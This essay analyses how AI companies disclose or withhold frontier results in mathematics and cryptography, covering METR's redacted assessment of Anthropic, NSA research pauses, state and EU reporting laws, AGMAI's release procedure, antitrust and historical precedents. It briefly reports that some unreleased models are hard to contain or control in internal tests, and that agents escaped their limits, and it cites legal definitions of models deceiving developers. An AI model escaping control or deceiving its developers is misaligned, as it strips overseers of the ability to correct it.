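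Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and its agreement let it say when a finding depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

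METR's assessment is stronger evidence than an ordinary company announcement because an independent group saw the data and put its name to a conclusion. It is weaker than an open study because readers who disagree can't redo the analysis. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

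### A difference between the public and private reports

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Publicly, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

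Brinsa adds that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

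Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, since it was consistent with the company's central estimate. But it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Without METR, outsiders could not have noticed these omissions.

### What employees told Axios

On November 24, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

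OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed a recent model's training so that it could improve security.

The story has so many sources that it is good evidence that people inside both companies are worried. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, because it includes no test results outsiders could examine. People who are alarmed may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who aren't. The claim that internal models are much stronger has better support, since unreleased models produced the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October results.

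Some of the people Axios spoke to would keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. This might reduce misuse, but outsiders would learn even less about those models. They could test a mathematics product on open problems, but they wouldn't know what the underlying model could do in cryptography or AI research, or how it behaved when staff tried to control it.

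### Telling the public without helping rivals

Anthropic's safety reason for the redactions is serious. If rapid progress is dangerous, a report that helps every developer move faster could do harm, even if it is meant to warn people. Anthropic also profits from keeping its methods secret, so it has a commercial reason to make the same redactions. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

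The case for secrecy is strongest for information about methods. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis might show a rival where to spend its money, but the public would also need it to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the report. He also thinks Congress should demand to see the full version.

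The case for withholding results is weaker. A rival would learn very little about how to train a model from the statement that acceleration might exceed a factor of two. It might invest more after hearing that such a speed-up was possible, but Anthropic allowed METR to publish roughly that figure in November. A rival would also learn much less from success rates, attempt counts and the dates when a model crossed a threshold than from a training method.

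For open problems in mathematics, publishing a full proof can be safer than hinting at one. A rumour that someone had solved a Millennium Prize problem helped to start OpenAI's expensive campaign in September. Publishing a complete proof ends the race to solve that problem, and the Lean files for the Riemann hypothesis contain neither Claude's parameters nor its training data. Rivals do learn that a model can produce such a proof, but they would learn that from a rumour too. This argument doesn't apply to an attack on encryption, because publishing the attack would itself be dangerous.

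Companies should have to give a specific reason for withholding a result, but they can reasonably keep most training methods private. Whether the law should require them to report anything is a separate question.

### What an evaluator with confidential access can settle

An evaluator who sees private documents can check whether a company's public statements match them, as METR did with the August report. The evaluator could also count failed attempts, read the prompts behind a famous result, and test a model before the company adds safeguards for the public. None of this requires the company to reveal its methods to rivals.

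Such an evaluator can also disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report didn't "adequately support" its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to a staff survey with too few participants and poorly framed questions. For a later version, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared the list of survey questions and private results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Despite the criticism, Anthropic gave METR access for the longer assessment that began in August.

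Still, Anthropic chose to give that access and could redact any non-public information. An evaluator in this position may worry that the company won't invite it back, even if it takes no money. Nobody has shown that this influenced METR, and the May review suggests that it didn't. A second evaluator with the same access would let outsiders check whether two groups reached the same conclusion from evidence that neither could publish.

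Outsiders with access to only one company also can't tell how far ahead of its competitors it is. METR's figures for Anthropic don't cover OpenAI's private models. To learn whether a restriction at one company would delay a discovery, outsiders need to compare several companies.

Evaluators can't report an ability that nobody has found yet. METR finished its work at Anthropic on October 29, and Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis 17 days later. Even perfect access in October couldn't have revealed a finished proof, though it might have revealed that one was getting closer. Evaluators would have a better chance of noticing such progress if they had regular access instead of occasional visits, and if they could try the model themselves on problems that the company's staff had not attempted.

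## Who sets the rules on attempts and disclosure

METR could study Anthropic's private models only because Anthropic agreed. Governments and mathematicians also want a say in which problems a model attempts and what a company tells people about the results. They have different ways to influence these decisions, and companies could also make rules together.

| Source of rules | What the rules cover | Whom they bind | Who enforces them |
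|---|---|---|---|
| A company's instructions and safety policy | Attempts, access to models, releases | The company's own staff | The company, which can also change the rules |
| Governments | Risk assessments and incidents by law; attempts to break encryption by request | Companies that operate in the territory | Regulators and courts for laws; nobody in particular for requests |
| Scholarly bodies | Mostly how to publish a result | People who want a journal paper, a prize or their colleagues' respect | Editors and prize committees |
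| Agreements between companies | Whatever the companies choose | The companies that sign | The signatories, if a court lets the agreement stand |

### Company policies

A company can restrict its own models faster than anyone else can. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release Astra 6.1 because the model failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. So a company will sometimes follow its own rule even when that is expensive. But OpenAI ran the tests and decided what the results meant, and if it had released the model anyway, outsiders might never have known it had broken a rule.

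Safety policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are mostly about what a model can do. The April 2025 version tracks abilities that could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A proof about points in the plane fits none of these categories. An attack on a cipher might count as a cyber ability, but the framework mainly sets out which safeguards a model needs once it has a dangerous ability. Mark Chen's instruction on cryptography went further and told staff not to look for such attacks.

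### Requests from the US government

The NSA may have prompted Chen's instruction. On December 6, Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Anthropic paused in October and Google's work nearly stopped in November. These details come from two anonymous sources, and neither Anthropic nor Google replied to Reuters. The account is more credible because The New York Times had already reported on December 3 that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

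If this account is right, the best-documented restriction on attempts began as a government request that reached at least three companies. The restriction covers only one subject, and nothing suggests that the NSA asked anyone to avoid other areas of mathematics.

The pauses evidently had limits. Anthropic published its lattice papers on November 30. Linford (2026) reports in *Google's AI writes a math proof as encryption rumors spread* that by November 27 Google had posted a proof about factoring integers that its agents wrote after a single human prompt. Both companies could have finished the work before they paused, and a theorem about factoring doesn't necessarily help anyone factor faster. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA approved these papers or its request didn't cover them.

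The NSA is now considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, the agency would see any significant finding first, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Altman said on *The a16z Show* that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it, because the government has a strong interest in encryption.

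*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) describes several objections from security experts. The companies hire researchers from all over the world, and a clearance rule could shut foreign employees out of research they had started. Developers in other countries would carry on with the work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. If they are right, a pause by US companies might delay a discovery by about three months, and longer only if Chinese companies chose not to look for it.

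A clearance rule would also have to define what counts as cryptography. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis didn't look like cryptography until Nigel Smart built on it. An agency that wanted to catch such results early would have to vet people who have never worked on a cipher.

US officials have also influenced who gets access to new models. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, and the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government also asked US companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests them, but dropped that request in October (Linford, 2026, *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*).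 Such requests can give one government information that another lacks, and citizens of either country have no obvious way to challenge them.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring reports about unreleased models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of *catastrophic risk* from using their models internally.

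The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model would have to contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight
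- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A new way to break a cipher doesn't fit this definition well. Thieves who used it to empty bank accounts could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage, but people would have carried out the attack, using mathematics that a model had found earlier. So SB 53 probably doesn't require a company to report such a method, however dangerous it is. Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but not the discovery of a new ability.

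SB 53 gives company policies some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, an instruction like Chen's isn't part of a published framework, so the state couldn't fine the company for ignoring it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, follows California's law closely, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it requires no reports yet. Even after it takes effect, a new attack on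 a cipher will probably fall outside it for the same reason as in California.

The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply with the act. Under the act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. The Commission learns from this notice that the model exists, but very little about what it can do. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter assess four named risks, including *cyber offence* (help with large-scale cyberattacks). They then send a report to the Commission's AI Office around the time they put the model on the market.

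A method for breaking widely used encryption fits the EU's idea of cyber offence much better than it fits California's definition. But the report is due when a model goes on sale, and the act mostly exempts research and testing before that point. A company that uses a model only for its own mathematics could therefore keep a new ability to itself for a long time. The code also sets no fixed threshold for deaths or dollar losses. Each company defines the levels of risk it will accept and explains them to the AI Office.

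The AI Office can ask questions even when no report is due. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the office sent its first enforcement requests under the act to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, after agents had escaped their limits. Such incidents attract a regulator's attention because people outside the company notice them, but nobody outside sees a proof that stays on a company's server. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to tell anyone that its private model has solved a harmless open problem.

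### AGMAI's release procedure

Mathematicians have written much more detailed rules than legislators have, but they can't make companies follow them. AGMAI says on its website that it has no decision-making power at any company.

Its procedure for releasing a result depends on whether anybody understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody does, AGMAI wants the company to go through seven steps. OpenAI's release of October 6 came a week after the recommendations:

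| What AGMAI recommends | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite the papers that introduced each idea, even if the model found the idea independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Rewrite each proof as a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and standard terms | Published papers of very uneven quality |
| Deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with a procedure for revisions |
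| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average figure for computing |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible, and say which ones are unfinished | Provided Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the papers |
| Explain how the problems were chosen, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems, with little about how it chose them |
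| Pay for the work of understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Most of these steps address complaints that mathematicians had already made. In August, Stephen Miller objected that Astra's proof used his argument without crediting it, an omission that a proper literature search might have caught. AGMAI's wording would also require a company to cite Miller even if its model had never seen his paper.

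An independent repository matters most when papers have to be withdrawn or repaired, as happened in October. When the company also runs the archive, readers depend on the company to record the changes honestly. OpenAI said it was still exploring sites hosted by the mathematical community. It was at least open about the state of the proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the company's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

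AGMAI and OpenAI may disagree about who should decide what to fund. AGMAI thinks established nonprofit institutions should decide, rather than the companies or AGMAI itself. OpenAI promised to pay for workshops but hasn't said who will choose them. If OpenAI chooses, it will also influence which results people study first, and it has an interest in favoring impressive ones.

OpenAI partly followed the procedure, most closely on formal proofs and the number of attempts, and least closely on prompts. It is the only company known to have responded publicly to AGMAI, though AGMAI offers its advice to any company whose models are likely to affect mathematics.

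Later releases from other companies followed parts of the procedure, perhaps by coincidence. The Lean code for Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably longer than all the Lean that people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). That far exceeds what AGMAI asked for on formal proof, but the release had no traditional paper and so fell well short on readable exposition. Google DeepMind, by contrast, published two number theory papers in December, written by a team of agents, but had not yet released the Lean code, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*.

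Companies seem to find the technical steps easier than the human ones. A model can search the literature, write Lean and draft an introduction for the price of the computing. A specialist needs months to understand a 200-page argument, and spending more money can't speed this up much.

### What journals and prizes can enforce

Unlike AGMAI, the Clay Mathematics Institute has a prize it can withhold. It has called the Riemann proof historic but won't yet pay the $1 million, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Under its rules, a formal proof is not enough; mathematicians must also understand and broadly accept the argument.

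The money hardly matters to a company as rich as Anthropic, but the decision gives mathematicians a public reason to keep asking for an explanation. A company that wants credit as well as publicity will have to help provide one.

Journals could set conditions too. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. In the paper's own statement, Kretschmer reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to help find examples, check facts and recall forgotten words. Such a rule would work well for academics, whose careers depend on publishing in journals, but it would have much less effect on OpenAI, which doesn't depend on them.

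Journals are slow, which gives companies an understandable reason to avoid them. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's article on the Leiden Declaration. At that pace, several newer models would come out while the October release was still in review.

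Some mathematicians have concluded that their profession can't handle this alone. On the day of the Riemann announcement, AHM (2026) said that AI companies "urgently require democratic oversight" and that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean community confirmed it the next day, but AHM's complaint that no human understood the proof was much harder to answer.

### Why a shared pledge might be illegal

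If one company leaves a problem alone, a rival can solve it and take the credit. A shared pledge would remove that worry, but it might break US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

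The subscribers will probably find it hardest to prove that an agreement exists. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a claim can't rest only on the fact that competitors acted alike. Several executives may each believe that AI is moving too fast and say so for that reason. Asking the government for regulation is generally protected, even if the regulation would reduce competition.

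A signed pledge not to attempt certain problems would give the subscribers the proof of an agreement that they need. The companies would then have to defend the pledge's effects, and safety is a weaker defence than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that a group can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Agreements to hold back research have also led to legal action. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

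The antitrust risk of a joint pledge depends on what it covers. AI companies don't sell attacks on ciphers, so customers would lose very little if several companies agreed not to look for them. But companies do advertise mathematical ability, and customers pay for it. A pledge to leave all famous open problems alone would limit competition in that ability, and subscribers could argue that they were getting worse models. So the broad halt AGMAI wants would be riskier as a joint pledge than a narrow one on encryption. Each company could still decide independently to stop after reading AGMAI's request, because that wouldn't be an agreement.

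The companies could still be sued over the pauses, even though the NSA was involved. If each company agreed separately with the agency, there may be no agreement between competitors. If they coordinated, an informal request would be weak protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by saying that officials had known and approved. The Defense Production Act gives a defence to companies that join a voluntary agreement under a formal government procedure, but no such agreement on cryptography research is publicly known. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for a pledge limited to breaking encryption.

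### Two earlier attempts at restraint

In February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues, including Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, to withhold measurements of the neutrons released when a uranium atom splits. He had realized that if each split released enough neutrons to split other atoms, a bomb might be possible. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, and in April it reported about 3.5 neutrons per split. That month, German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

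The second attempt worked better. By 1940 Europe was at war, and the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could hold them back. Louis Turner's paper on getting energy from the common form of uranium reached the *Physical Review* in May 1940 and appeared in 1946 with its original date, so Turner kept the credit. Enrico Fermi held back a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a worse figure for graphite and relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this mattered.

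Scientists' voluntary silence on fission also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on the subject, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The voluntary system ended when the US government took over the research and made secrecy compulsory. After the war, the government released some of what it knew and restricted the rest under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

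The NSA's first arrangement with cryptographers was milder. In 1977 an agency employee warned an engineering society that publishing research on ciphers might break the laws on exporting weapons. Academics were alarmed, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, proposed talks. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes but couldn't forbid publication. The computer scientist George Davida, a member of the group, dissented. In 1978 the government had briefly put a secrecy order on one of his inventions.

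This system faded away. Some authors sent papers, but many never did, and the field grew too large and too international for one agency to review. In 1989, after the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, the activist John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online. The government relied on export controls in the 1990s and eventually gave up most of those as well.

AI companies resemble the physicists of 1940 in that only a few organizations can do the most advanced work, but those physicists shared an enemy, while AI companies compete with one another and sell to the public. Both systems controlled publication and left people free to do the research, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban on attempts would last. One idea from Breit's committee is worth copying. Scientists will find it much easier to keep a result secret if someone trustworthy records the date, and a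 company could get the same protection by publishing an encrypted copy of its proof.

### Two invented results

Suppose an unreleased model produces two results in the same week. One is a theorem about knots that has no known use and that nobody at the company understands. The other is a method for recovering the key of a widely used cipher in 2^90 steps, when the best published attack takes 2^128. A supercomputer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 11 trillion years to run the published attack and about 39 years to run the new one. A government with 40 such machines could therefore break a key in about a year, but an ordinary thief still couldn't break one.

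The company doesn't have to tell anyone about the knot theorem. The theorem carries no catastrophic risk, so the company has nothing to report to California or the AI Office, and the NSA has no reason to want it. Under AGMAI, it would have been better if the company hadn't tried the problem, but now that the theorem exists, the proof should be published as soon as possible. If the company keeps the proof private, it breaks no law, and a PhD student could spend three years on the same question. AGMAI says that financial support should depend on how important and complex a result is, but it doesn't say who decides how important a theorem about knots is.

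The same procedure would be disastrous for the cipher, because AGMAI's steps for an initial release include publishing the prompts and the proof, with no exception for dangerous results. The company would do better to follow coordinated disclosure, as in December. In the United States it would probably tell the government, though SB 53 seems not to require this. Under the NSA's proposal, the agency would see the method first. A bank in Frankfurt that uses the same cipher would have no right to be told. The EU's code would become relevant only if the company decided to sell the model.

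A restriction on attempts doesn't help if the model finds the attack while working on knots, because nobody attempted anything forbidden. The employee who reads the output needs to know whether to stop the run, who may see the logs and whom to call, but neither the reported version of Chen's instruction nor any of the laws covers this. An accidental discovery like this could easily happen, since Anthropic's August run also produced a theorem that nobody had asked for.

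The company could also publish the knot theorem in good faith, and a month later somebody could turn it into an attack on another cipher. There is no rule on who should check for such uses before publication, and if the NSA did it, mathematicians would again be sending their papers to an intelligence agency.

Suppose instead that the model had spent a month attacking the cipher and failed. This would be useful and reassuring news for everyone who relies on the cipher, and the cryptographers on CIRG have asked companies for this kind of evidence. But the laws are about risks and incidents, and AGMAI's count of failures is due only when a company releases results, so a company can keep the failure private, just as it could a success.

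The company also has to decide how long to keep the attack secret. Turner's paper came out after six years because the war had ended. Replacing a cipher has no clear end, because some old machines will keep using it for decades. Someone would have to pick a date or a condition, such as the share of internet traffic that has switched to another cipher. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't announced a date or condition for the weaknesses they are withholding now.
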